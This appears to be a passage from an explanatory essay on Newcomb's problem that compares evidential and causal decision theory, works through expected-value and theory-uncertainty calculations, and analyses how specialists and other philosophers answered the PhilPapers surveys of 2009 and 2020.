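# How training in decision theory affects choices in Newcomb's problem

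## Newcomb's problem and the two main answers

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose when outcomes are uncertain. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. It has lasted because two principles that most people accept in everyday decisions lead to opposite choices in it, and philosophers still disagree about which one to follow.

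### The set-up

A person faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, a predictor, a being or machine with an excellent record, forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left that box empty if it expected two-boxing. Nothing the person does now will change the contents of either box, and the person knows all of this.

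The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lays out the four possible results in a table:

| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor need not be supernatural. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), the puzzle columnist Martin Gardner printed a comment by Nozick, who suggested imagining a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains to check a theory of human psychology. Nozick also closed a loophole by specifying that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects someone to decide by a random event such as a coin toss.

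In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) spells out some further conditions that most discussions leave unstated. The person cares only about the money, values each extra dollar as much as the last, and plays once, so they have no reason to build a reputation for a later round. They also have plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes.

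### The argument for one box

The predictor will very probably have foreseen the choice, in which case someone who takes only the opaque box leaves with a million dollars, and someone who takes both finds the opaque box empty and leaves with a thousand.

To put numbers on this, let p be the probability that the forecast matches the choice, whichever choice that is. A one-boxer gets the million if the forecast was right and nothing if it was wrong. A two-boxer gets $1,000 for certain, plus the million if the forecast was wrong. The expected values, meaning the averages of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, are therefore:

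- One-boxing: p × 1,000,000
- Two-boxing: (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

| Accuracy p | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Setting the two expressions equal gives 2,000,000 × p = 1,001,000, so the break-even point is p = 0.5005. By this calculation, one-boxing is the better bet even if the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin toss. The break-even point rises as the prizes get closer in size, and would be 0.55 if the hidden prize were only ten times the visible one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Problem Set 5* (2019), from a course on paradox and infinity, has students work through a version with $10 in one box, a possible $100 in the other and a predictor who is right 60% of the time. One-boxing is then worth $60 and two-boxing $50.

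People's intuitions may not follow the arithmetic when the predictor's accuracy is that low. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, and he thought the puzzle needed a predictor who was almost certain to be right. Neal disagrees and expects that many people would still take one box at 0.6.

### The argument for both boxes

The opposing argument, for taking both boxes, does not rely on the predictor's record. The opaque box already either contains the million or is empty. If it contains the million, the two-boxer leaves with $1,001,000 and the one-boxer with $1,000,000. If it is empty, the two-boxer leaves with $1,000 and the one-boxer with nothing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either case. Decision theorists call this the dominance argument, because an option is dominant when it beats the alternative in every possible state of the world. Nozick made the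 argument more vivid by giving the opaque box a transparent back and having someone stare into it for a week before the choice. An onlooker who wished the chooser well would want them to take both boxes, whatever was inside.

Dominance reasoning can go badly wrong, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who decides not to study for an exam because studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass and also if he is going to fail. His reasoning fails because studying changes his chance of passing. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out that the dominance argument for two-boxing also depends on how one draws the table. If the columns are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or nothing, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither choice dominates.

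So a defender of two-boxing has to explain why the first table is the right one. One natural rule is to trust dominance only when the probabilities of the columns stay the same whatever one chooses. That rule blocks the student's bad reasoning, but it also blocks two-boxing, since a full box is far more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing. Nozick considered the rule and rejected it because of cases like this one. A man knows that one of two men was his father. One died in his thirties of a hereditary disease whose gene also gives its carriers a scholarly bent. The other had neither the disease nor the bent. The son would enjoy an academic career somewhat more than a career in baseball, but he chooses baseball because he reasons that this would make it less likely that he carries the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice of career is evidence about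 who his father was but has no influence on it.

Nozick concluded that dominance is safe as long as the act does not influence the state, even if the two are correlated. But he cautioned that an easy example does not by itself settle a hard case that resembles it, because whatever makes the case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently. Schmidtz and Wright accept the causal lesson but think its application depends on what the chooser knows. Someone who knows that the choice does not affect what is in the box should take both boxes, they argue, while someone who cannot rule out an influence has a reason to take only one.

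There is a calculation to go with this argument as well. Let q be the probability, in the person's own estimate, that the million is already in the box. Since the choice cannot affect the contents, the same q goes into both lines:

- One-boxing: q × 1,000,000
- Two-boxing: q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

A person who is 99% sure that the opaque box is empty can expect $10,000 on average from taking it alone and $11,000 from taking both boxes. For someone who is 99% sure that it is full, the figures are $990,000 and $991,000. The difference is $1,000 for every value of q, so this calculation always favors taking both boxes, regardless of the predictor's accuracy.

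### Evidential and causal decision theory

The two calculations are instances of two general theories. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by the value of the outcomes they are evidence for. It weights each outcome by the probability of the relevant state given that the person performs the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the value of the outcomes they bring about. It weights each outcome by the probability that the state would come about if the person performed the act, which is the state's unconditional probability when the act has no influence on it. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) writes that, in statistical terms, EDT ranks acts by their correlation with good outcomes and CDT ranks them by their causal effect on outcomes.

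The two theories agree about most everyday choices, because an act that is good evidence of a good result usually helps to cause it. They also agree if a fair coin, instead of a predictor, decides whether the second box is full. One-boxing is then no longer evidence that the box is full, so both theories recommend taking both boxes. EDT favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem only because the choice is linked to the forecast.

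The philosopher James Joyce, a defender of CDT, describes the difference as one between an act's "auspiciousness", its value as news, and its "efficacy", its value as a thing to do. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, an experimental study of lay answers to the problem, illustrates the distinction with a person who wakes up after choosing and cannot remember the choice. Even a committed two-boxer in that position might well hope to learn that they had taken one box, since that would almost certainly mean they were rich. Joyce thinks people feel torn over Newcomb's problem because the two kinds of value favor different choices, and that efficacy should take priority in deciding how to act.

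Several other theories also recommend one-boxing. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes one of them as a rival to both causal and evidential decision theory. In this theory, a person asks which output of their decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, and takes one box because a good predictor has already modelled that procedure.

CDT usually recommends taking two boxes and EDT one, but there are exceptions for both. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor could only work by simulating the person's thoughts in detail, so the person could not tell whether they were the original or the simulation. If they were the simulation, their choice would cause the opaque box to be full or empty, and Neal concludes that CDT then recommends taking one box. Some refined versions of EDT recommend taking two.

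A further exception arises when people know something about themselves that gives them a clue to the forecast, because the evidential calculation assumes they have none. Neal discusses a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses, and EDT then also recommends taking both. Anyone who has studied the problem and suspects that the predictor goes by people's education may be in a similar position.

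### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The most familiar objection to two-boxing is that one-boxers end up with more money. David Lewis, a leading causal theorist, reported and answered this objection in a short 1981 paper, *Why Ain'cha Rich?*. As he puts it, one-boxers have their millions and two-boxers have their thousands, and one-boxers take this to show that two-boxers reasoned badly. Two-boxers agree that one-boxers end up richer. Nozick noticed that many letters from *Scientific American* readers treated two-boxing as an attempt to outwit the predictor, which he thought missed the point. The two-boxer expects to leave with $1,000 and still thinks that taking both boxes is right.

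Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a million dollars to turn down. The opaque box was already empty when they chose, and they took the most money available. The predictor had set the million aside for people it expected to choose irrationally, and anyone who is good at forecasting behaviour can arrange for irrational people to do well. Jack Spencer, in *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 essay collection, explains that causal theorists make the comparison fairer by comparing people who faced the same contents. Among those with a full opaque box, two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and one-boxers with $1,000,000. Among those with an empty one, two-boxers leave with $1,000 and one-boxers with nothing.

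One-boxers have answers to this. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, agrees that the comparison should be between people with equal opportunities, but he counts an outcome as an opportunity if the person's confidence in it shifts with what they intend to do. By that standard, everyone who faces a reliable but imperfect predictor has the same opportunities, and one-boxers are again richer on average. Spencer objects that one could then improve people's opportunities merely by deluding them about their prospects. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the charge that the predictor rewards irrationality. They grant that a problem would be unfair if it paid people for using a particular method, such as always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet. But they point out that Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes it expects a person to take, and a person can take one box for any reason.

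Lewis did not think his reply would persuade a convinced opponent. He tried to construct a mirror-image case, in which a predictor openly rewards whatever choice EDT counts as irrational, but the case contradicts itself because EDT counts a choice as rational once people expect it to bring the million. Evidentialists therefore never have to accept, as Lewis did, that irrational choices can be foreseeably rewarded, and he called the result "a standoff".

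According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theory can allow that it is rational to develop a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction, because the disposition would help cause the million to be there. Under the theory, it would still be irrational to leave the $1,000 behind once the boxes are full or empty.

Nozick found that the friends and students he asked split almost evenly, with each half thinking the other was being silly. Since then, most specialists in decision theory have said they would take both boxes, while most polls of the public and of students have found a majority for taking only one. Studying the arguments may have changed the specialists' minds, or people who already favoured two boxes may have been more likely to enter the field and stay. Specialists may also have picked up the answer their teachers preferred. Some of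 the difference may also arise because the polls did not all use the same question.

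## What an answer to the problem can express

Two people who say "I would take both boxes" can mean different things. One may be judging which choice is rational, while the other is guessing how they would behave with the money in front of them. A poll counts these as the same answer. The sentence can have at least five meanings, each answering a different question.

| What the answer reports | The question it answers | What would bear it out |
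|---|---|---|
| A verdict | Which choice is rational? | A sound argument |
| A forecast | Which would you take? | The person's later choice |
| An act | Which do you take, now, for money? | The choice itself |
| A wish | Which type of person would you rather be? | What the person would give up to become that type |
| A theory | Which general rule for choosing do you accept? | The person's verdicts across many cases |

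A person's disposition is what they would actually do with something at stake. Their act shows it, and their forecast of their own choice is an estimate of it. Their verdict, wish and theory may or may not shape it.

Lewis wrote that he thought it rational to take both boxes. This is a judgment about which choice is rational, and whether it is correct does not depend on what he would have done himself. The participants in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* were asked "What do you do?", which asks for an imagined act. Some people will answer that question with the choice they think is rational and others with the choice they think they would make, and readers cannot tell from the reply which one was meant.

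A person's view of which choice is rational can differ from their prediction of what they would choose. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky suspects that people find it easy to call two-boxing reasonable when the money isn't actually in front of them. He asks the reader to imagine a daughter with a disease that kills 90% of patients. The visible box holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the opaque box may hold one with a 95% chance. A parent could accept the dominance argument and still expect to take only the opaque box. That prediction could itself be wrong, since few people have ever faced a choice like this.

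### News value and efficacy

The clearest case of someone who wishes for one thing and chooses another comes from James Joyce, the causal theorist who separated an act's value as news from its efficacy. Joyce uses a version of the problem without boxes, which Greene (2018) quotes in full in *Success-First Decision Theories*. On a Monday, a rich psychologist offers someone a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he predicted their answer and paid $1,000,000 into their bank account only if he expected them to refuse. Accepting the bill corresponds to two-boxing and refusing it to one-boxing. Greene thinks this version makes it especially clear that refusing the bill achieves nothing.

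EDT maximises one average, news value, and CDT maximises another, efficacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew this distinction in 1978, calling news value "value" and efficacy "utility". They argued that efficacy is the genuine expected utility.

Joyce's causal theorist is called Rachel. She takes the thousand, and she knows in advance that she is the kind of person who will. Suppose the psychologist is right 99% of the time. Rachel is then 99% sure that he has paid in nothing, and her two sets of figures look like this:

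| | News value | Efficacy, given what Rachel knows about herself |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the thousand | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Take the thousand | $11,000 | $11,000 |

The two measures agree on the value of the act that Rachel expects to perform, but differ by $980,000 on the value of refusing. Learning that she had refused would be very good news, because it would mean that she had misjudged herself and that the psychologist had probably predicted her refusal, but refusing would not put money in the account if it were empty.

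Richard Jeffrey, whose work gave evidential decision theory its standard form, denied that an act's value as news differs from its value as a choice while a person is still deliberating, because that person "makes the news". On Jeffrey's view, anyone who would be glad to learn that they had refused already has a reason to refuse. People who have never studied decision theory do not seem to draw the distinction naturally, since most of the lay two-boxers in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* hoped to learn that they had two-boxed.

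### Wanting to be the one-boxing type

Read the Sequences reproduces a dialogue in which Rachel's friend Irene, who refused the $1,000 and is rich, asks whether Rachel wishes she were like her. Rachel says yes, because the psychologist would have deposited the million if she were the type to refuse. Irene takes this as an admission that accepting the money was a mistake. Joyce replies that Rachel is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger, 2019) quotes his stronger claim, from elsewhere in the same discussion, that Irene's own choice was irrational and cost her $1,000.

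Rachel would act on her wish if she had the chance early enough. Suppose she hears on Thursday that the psychologist will examine her the next day. She can expect $990,000 if she can bind herself to refuse the $1,000, and $11,000 if she cannot. Binding herself would help to cause the deposit, so causal decision theory recommends paying up to $979,000 for it. By Monday the deposit is settled and being bound costs her $1,000, so the same theory recommends paying any smaller sum to get free. But she cannot plan to do both. If she had a way out on Monday, a good predictor would probably have foreseen that she would use it, so only a commitment she cannot undo is worth much on Thursday.

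If the commitment holds, Rachel refuses the thousand on Monday without changing her theory or her judgment that refusing is irrational. The same can happen to someone who cultivates a disposition to one-box instead of making a binding commitment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists can even criticise an ordinary two-boxer for preparing badly and still hold that two-boxing was rational in the resulting circumstances.

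Yudkowsky finds Rachel's position unstable. He argues that because the psychologist pays only for an expected choice, Rachel envies Irene only for a choice Rachel could have made herself, and that a rational person should simply do the act they envy. Causal theorists answer that Rachel envies the money Irene had available. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* makes this reply with a game in which both boxes are transparent. Fred sees a million dollars in the left box and a thousand in the other, and takes only the million. He goes home far richer than two players whose left boxes were empty, but Chloe, the two-boxer in the story, thinks he still made a mistake.

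Greene helps explain why this exchange tends to end without agreement. He treats each side's claim as the result of an imaginary experiment. One experiment varies the act and holds fixed everything that the act does not influence, including the prediction. In it, people who accept the thousand always end up $1,000 better off than they would have been otherwise. The other experiment varies the decision theory that people follow before the psychologist examines them. Those who follow a theory that recommends refusing the thousand then tend to get the million. Both results follow from the description of the case, and both are about causes. The two sides disagree about which experiment determines what it is rational to do. David Gauthier, whom Greene quotes, chose the second. He counted a disposition as rational if its holder can expect to do at least as well with it as with any alternative.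 So a one-boxer may be judging a disposition and a two-boxer a single act.

### One answer, several theories

People can choose two boxes without accepting causal decision theory, or one box without accepting evidential decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes critics who agree that two-boxing is rational but reject the causal principles that usually support it. Some distrust the notion of causation because no one has defined it in terms of observable events, and they look for a rule that supports two-boxing without relying on causation.

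One-boxers' reasons are at least as varied as two-boxers'. Viger and colleagues recommend one box because they think a rational decision has to fit with the rest of a person's psychology, which also shaped the prediction. If the predictor's record were a run of lucky guesses, they would take both boxes. Greene defends what he calls success-first theories, which judge a decision theory by how well its followers tend to do.

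A researcher can distinguish these positions only by asking several questions. Greene notes that in the transparent version, where the chooser sees whether the million is there, evidential theorists take both boxes because their choice no longer gives them evidence about the contents. His success-first theorists still take one. If a fair coin toss determines whether the million is in the box, no one has a reason to leave the thousand behind.

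| | Standard problem | Both boxes transparent | A fair coin fills the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Two | Two | Two |
| Evidential decision theory | One | Two | Two |
| Success-first theory | One | One | Two |

Someone who has accepted one of these theories, rather than just learned its answer to Newcomb's problem, should give all the answers in that theory's row.

### Choosing while unsure of the theory

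The people described so far are certain of their decision theory. Few people have good reason to be, given how long capable philosophers have disagreed, and even a little doubt can lead someone to choose differently from what their preferred theory recommends.

Nozick came to this view himself. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), he began as a lukewarm two-boxer and later gave weight to both arguments. He was persuaded by the effect of changing the sum in the visible box. Hardly anyone wants to risk a million dollars if that box holds $1, but leaving it behind looks foolish if it holds $900,000. The structure of the problem is the same in both versions, and someone with complete faith in either argument would choose the same way in both. Schmidtz and Wright quote Nozick's conclusion, in his 1993 book *The Nature of Rationality*, that absolute confidence in any one decision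 principle would be unreasonable.

MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, developed the idea into a rule for choosing under such doubt. A person works out how good each option is according to each theory, weights the results by how likely they think each theory is to be correct, and takes the option with the highest total. The standard problem with a 99% accurate predictor shows how lopsided the result can be. EDT favours one-boxing by $979,000, while CDT favours two-boxing by only $1,000. Let c be the person's credence in EDT, meaning the probability they give to its being correct, and suppose that CDT gets the rest. One-boxing comes out ahead when

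c × 979,000 > (1 − c) × 1,000

which holds once c exceeds 1,000 / 980,000, or about 0.1%.

Someone who thinks CDT is 70% likely to be right and EDT 30% likely will say, if asked, that two-boxing is probably the rational choice. But if they choose by multiplying the amount at stake under each theory by the probability that the theory is right, the case for one-boxing is worth 0.3 × $979,000, or $293,700, and the case for two-boxing is worth 0.7 × $1,000, or $700. They then take one box, even though they can still think CDT is better supported. Someone who weighs the theories this way would take both boxes only if they gave EDT less than about one chance in a thousand of being right.

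For a hidden prize M, a visible prize K and a predictor with accuracy p, the threshold for c is K / ((2p − 1) × M). Accuracy makes little difference at the usual stakes. Even if the predictor is right only 60% of the time, the threshold is 0.5%. The visible prize matters much more. The table varies it and keeps the hidden prize at $1,000,000 and the accuracy at 99%.

| Visible prize | EDT's margin for one box | CDT's margin for two boxes | Credence in EDT needed to take one box |
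|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $980,000 | $0 | Any at all |
| $1 | $979,999 | $1 | 0.0001% |
| $1,000 | $979,000 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| $100,000 | $880,000 | $100,000 | 10% |
| $490,000 | $490,000 | $490,000 | 50% |
| $900,000 | $80,000 | $900,000 | 92% |
| $980,000 | $0 | $980,000 | Not even certainty: EDT is then indifferent |

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, use cases like the first and last rows to argue that a person should take this kind of doubt into account. When one theory is indifferent and the other is not, even someone who is 90% confident in the indifferent theory loses nothing, by that theory's standard, by following the other. They also imagine a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. The book costs $5, and its reader has to decide whether ten people live or one. Most people would surely buy it, but a committed causal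 theorist and a committed evidential theorist would each regard the $5 as wasted, because each could make what they consider the right choice without the book.

There is also some evidence that people respond to stakes as the rule predicts. MacAskill and colleagues report that participants in a study they ran with others were more likely to one-box when the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT. But doubt about the story could produce the same pattern as doubt about CDT. Schmidtz and Wright think one-boxers may doubt the story, and they imagine thumping noises under the stage and a predictor who also works as a magician. Suppose someone is certain of CDT but thinks there is a small probability, r, that their choice somehow influences the contents with 99% reliability. CDT then recommends one box when r × 979,000 > (1 − r) × 1,000. This is the same inequality as before, so the threshold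 is again about 0.1%. At the usual stakes, then, someone could take one box because they are confident in EDT, slightly doubt CDT or slightly doubt the story about the predictor.

### Whether the theories share a scale

The calculation adds EDT's dollars to CDT's dollars, and a critic may object that these are different quantities. People who are unsure which moral theory is true face the same difficulty. Someone torn between a theory that counts lives and a theory that forbids killing may be unsure whether to push one man off a footbridge to save five others. To hedge, they would need to compare how bad the killing is under one theory with how bad four extra deaths are under the other, and neither theory provides a way to do this. If CDT and EDT are equally hard to compare, the figure of 0.1% has no meaning.

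MacAskill and colleagues reply that the comparison is much easier here. Two moral theories disagree about what is valuable, whereas CDT and EDT both start from whatever the person already values and recommend maximising its expected amount. They differ over which probability to use. A million dollars is therefore worth the same to the person under either theory, so the two margins are in the same unit.

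This choice of scale might still seem to favour EDT. Philosophers have a similar worry about comparing a theory that adds up everyone's welfare with one that averages it. If the two theories agree about a world with one inhabitant, the stakes are higher for the adding theory in every larger world, so it always wins. MacAskill and colleagues answer that their scale does not fix the result in this way, because the stakes are sometimes higher for CDT. The rows for $900,000 and $980,000 in the table above are examples.

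The reply seems good enough to give the calculation a meaning, but it does not show that people ought to hedge. Someone who doubts CDT and EDT should presumably also doubt the rule for weighing them. Under a rival rule, people act on the theory they find most probable, so someone with 51% credence in CDT would two-box. Choosing between these rules seems to require a further rule, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues regard this as a serious problem and leave it open. Nozick avoided part of it by treating his weights as the real force of each principle rather than as doubt about which one was correct. For interpreting polls, though, whether people do hedge matters more than whether they should, because anyone who hedges may endorse two-boxing but take one box.

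### What a predictor has to track

*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969), the original statement of the problem, describes a being who predicts what a person will choose in the situation they face. Of the five things an answer may report, only the act determines whether the prediction was right. The predictor has to fill the boxes before the person acts, so it has to base its prediction on the disposition that will produce the act.

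A predictor who relied on people's verdicts about which choice is rational would often do badly. If a hundred people sincerely say that two-boxing is rational, thirty of them might still take one box when a million dollars could be at stake. Some of the thirty may be hedging, some may have committed themselves in advance, and some may lose their nerve. A predictor relying on their statements would leave the opaque box empty for all hundred and be wrong about thirty. To be as accurate as the problem stipulates, the predictor has to identify those thirty.

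Viger and colleagues argue that if the predictor's success is no accident, some causal process must lead from the player's state at the interview to her final decision, and the predictor must be sensitive to signs of how that process will end. The player may be unaware of these signs and may change her mind several times before deciding. Her beliefs, desires, memory and habits of reasoning all contribute to the process. Her view on Newcomb's problem is one of these factors, and it is a useful clue only to the extent that it guides what she does.

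For the same reason, a person cannot get the million by resolving to take one box and switching at the last moment, since a good predictor would have foreseen the switch. Viger and colleagues compare this to a golfer with a sore shoulder who reasons that, because the ball has already left the club, she may as well abandon the follow-through. Players who swing with that plan hit the ball badly. Viger and colleagues conclude that one-boxing is rational. A causal theorist can agree with them about what the predictor bases its forecast on without accepting that conclusion. Rachel already agrees that her character shaped both the forecast and her choice, but she denies that this gives her a reason to leave the thousand behind on Monday.

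### How a changed disposition would show

Suppose a course in decision theory persuades students that the dominance argument is sound, and more of them answer "two boxes" at the end than at the beginning. Their verdicts have changed, but what they would actually choose might not have, so a good predictor might have no reason to change its forecasts.

Showing that the course changed a disposition requires evidence of what people do. The decisive evidence would be that people randomly assigned to the course took both boxes more often than people assigned to an unrelated course, with real money at stake and the prediction already fixed. Random assignment rules out self-selection. The choice should also be private, so that no one takes both boxes to please a teacher, and it should come some weeks later, in a setting that does not resemble an exam. The experimenter should ask which choice is rational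 only afterwards, because people who have just said that taking both boxes is rational may feel obliged to do so.

The size of the prizes matters too. Suppose the course raises a student's credence in CDT from 40% to 99%, with EDT getting the rest. At the traditional stakes, a student who weighs the theories by her credence in them takes one box both before and after the course, because her remaining 1% credence in EDT is still well above the threshold of 0.1%. An experiment with those stakes could miss the change in her view. The stakes are balanced when the visible prize equals (p − 0.5) times the hidden one, where p is the probability that the predictor is right. If p is 75% and the hidden prize is $10, the visible prize should be $2.50. Under each theory, the choice it recommends is then worth $2.50 more than the other, and the same student would switch from one box to two after the course.

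Even if the students did act differently, they might have learned only a habit of taking both boxes whenever they recognise the puzzle. That would be a real but narrow change in disposition, and conformity could produce it as easily as understanding. To help distinguish conformity from understanding, researchers could study the students' choices in unfamiliar problems that have the same structure but don't mention boxes or predictors.

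The predictor's accuracy is another way to check whether the course changed students' choices or only what they say. Suppose the predictor uses information gathered before the course and patterns learned from people who never took one. If the course changed only what students say, the forecasts should be about as accurate for them as for everyone else. If the course made them more likely to take both boxes, the predictor would overestimate how often they one-box and would put the money in the opaque box too often.

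## What specialists in decision theory answer

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, surveyed philosophers on Newcomb's problem in 2009 and again in 2020. Respondents stated their views with nothing at stake. Each time, most specialists in decision theory chose two boxes, and philosophers in general also favoured two boxes, but by a smaller margin. In polls of other populations, one box tends to be the more popular choice, according to *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*.

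### How PhilPapers put the question

*On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, by David Bourget and David Chalmers, reports that they invited 1,974 philosophers from 99 leading departments in 2009 and that 931 (47%) replied. People outside this group could also answer, which brought the total to 3,226 respondents, including 217 philosophy undergraduates. These undergraduates came across a survey meant for professionals and chose to take it, so they may not be typical of philosophy students.

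The full question in the PhilPapers surveys was "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" in both 2009 (PhilPapers, *The Survey questions*) and 2020 (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*). It did not describe the boxes, the sums of money or the predictor, so respondents had to know the problem already.

Respondents could "accept" an answer or "lean toward" it, and the published totals add the two together. *PhilPapers Survey 2020* (2020), a planning document for the second survey, lists the 2009 options, which also included accepting both answers, rejecting both, being undecided, finding the question too unclear, holding that there is no fact of the matter, and being "insufficiently familiar with the issue". The 2009 totals put all of these under "other", together with skipped questions, so they don't separate people who had never heard of Newcomb's problem from those who had studied it for years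 and concluded that it has no right answer.

Specialists identified themselves by listing decision theory as an area of specialisation. They could also list other areas, so the label covers both people who work almost entirely on decision theory and people for whom it is a sideline.

### The answers in 2009

*Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the counts for three groups:

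| Group in 2009 | Respondents | Two boxes | One box | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates | 217 | 16.1% | 18.4% | 65.4% |
| Faculty at the 99 departments | 931 | 31.4% | 21.3% | 47.4% |
| Specialists in decision theory | 31 | 61.3% | 25.8% | 12.9% |

Two-boxing appears almost four times as common among specialists as among undergraduates. But one-boxing is also more common among specialists, because more than half of the undergraduates (114, or 52.5%) gave no answer, saying they were insufficiently familiar with the problem.

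A fairer comparison leaves out everyone who did not choose a side. Nineteen specialists chose two boxes and eight chose one, so two-boxers made up 19 of 27, or 70%. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

| Group in 2009 | Two-boxers among those who chose a side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 47% (35 of 75) | 36% to 58% |
| Faculty | 60% (292 of 490) | 55% to 64% |
| Specialists | 70% (19 of 27) | 52% to 84% |

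The last column shows how uncertain each figure is, given the number of respondents. The intervals use the Wilson method, which works reasonably well for small samples. They are calculated as if the respondents were a random sample of their group, so they don't account for the possibility that people who answer surveys think differently from people who don't.

On these figures, a majority of specialists favoured two boxes, but that majority could have been narrow or overwhelming. The undergraduates could have been evenly split. Their share of two-boxers was 13 points lower than the faculty's, with an interval from about 1 to 25 points, so there was probably a difference, but its size is very unclear.

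The 2009 survey is weak evidence that specialists differ from their colleagues. Among faculty who chose a side, 70% of the specialists were two-boxers, compared with 59% of the others. The confidence interval for this 11-point gap runs from about −6 to 29 points. With only 27 specialists, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

### The answers in 2020

The second survey went to a much wider group of 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 (23%) completed it. The group included philosophers in ordinary teaching departments as well as leading research ones, and philosophers elsewhere in the world who publish in English.

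PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives percentages for the 1,071 respondents who answered the question and considered themselves familiar enough with it. The other 714 skipped it or said they did not know the problem well enough, more than for any of the other 39 questions that every respondent received. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post, adds figures for specialists and, separately, for departments comparable to those in the 2009 survey.

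| Group in 2020 | Familiar respondents | Two boxes | One box | Two-boxers among those who chose a side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All invited philosophers | 1,071 | 39% | 31% | 56% | 52% to 59% |
| All specialists | 48 | 73% | 21% | 78% | 64% to 87% |
| Philosophers in comparable departments | 470 | 43% | 28% | 61% | 55% to 66% |
| Specialists in comparable departments | 22 | 73% | 23% | 76% | 55% to 89% |

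Of the 48 specialists, about 35 (73%) were two-boxers and about 10 (21%) were one-boxers. The post gives the difference as 58 percentage points, but it is 52. The 2020 survey let people endorse more than one answer, so one or two respondents may be counted in both groups, but this makes little difference to the shares.

This survey gives much stronger evidence that specialists and other philosophers differ. Among non-specialists who chose a side, 54% were two-boxers. The specialists' share was 24 points higher, with an interval from about 11 to 36. Few questions in the survey showed as large a gap, though it was far larger in the philosophy of religion, where 78% of specialists who chose a side accepted theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers.

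The low response rate may have skewed the results, since men and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were more likely than others to reply. When the organisers reweighted the answers to match the gender and specialisms of the people they had invited, the overall share of two-boxers fell only from 56% to 55%. But reweighting cannot correct for traits the organisers could not observe, such as a taste for puzzles.

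Still, the figures are too close for a predictor to learn much from knowing that someone is a philosopher. Faculty are far less united than the philosophy students in the game-show story by Viger and colleagues. If people would do what they say, a predictor who forecast two boxes for every philosopher with a view would have been right about 56% of the time in 2020. The same forecast for specialists would have been right 78% of the time.

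### What changed between the surveys

PhilPapers warns readers not to compare its 2020 survey results with those for 2009, because the populations and the methods of counting differ. The published share of philosophers who two-box was 31.4% in 2009 and 39% in 2020, but the 2009 figure is a share of everyone who took the survey, while the 2020 figure leaves out people who skipped the question or did not know the problem. Counting those people, the 418 two-boxers of 2020 are 23.4% of the 1,785 respondents, and two-boxing appears to have fallen rather than risen.

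A closer comparison uses only the departments that resemble the original 99 and counts answers in the 2009 way. Hardly anything changed:

| | Two boxes, 2009 | Two boxes, 2020 | One box, 2009 | One box, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable departments | 31.4% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 20.1% |
| People who answered both surveys | 35.0% | 33.5% | 23.1% | 21.7% |

In the comparable departments, the share of two-boxers among those who chose a side rose from 60% to 61%, so the lower figure of 56% for the whole 2020 survey reflects its wider range of philosophers. The overall split also barely changed among people who answered both times, although some could have switched to two boxes while a similar number switched to one.

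Among specialists, the share of two-boxers rose from 70% in 2009 to 76% in the comparable departments in 2020. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, whose author thinks one-boxing is plainly correct, presents this as a sign that academic decision theory has got worse. The samples are too small to support a conclusion about a trend. If two of the eight one-boxers in 2009 had answered the other way, the share that year would have been 78%.

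### Other specialisms

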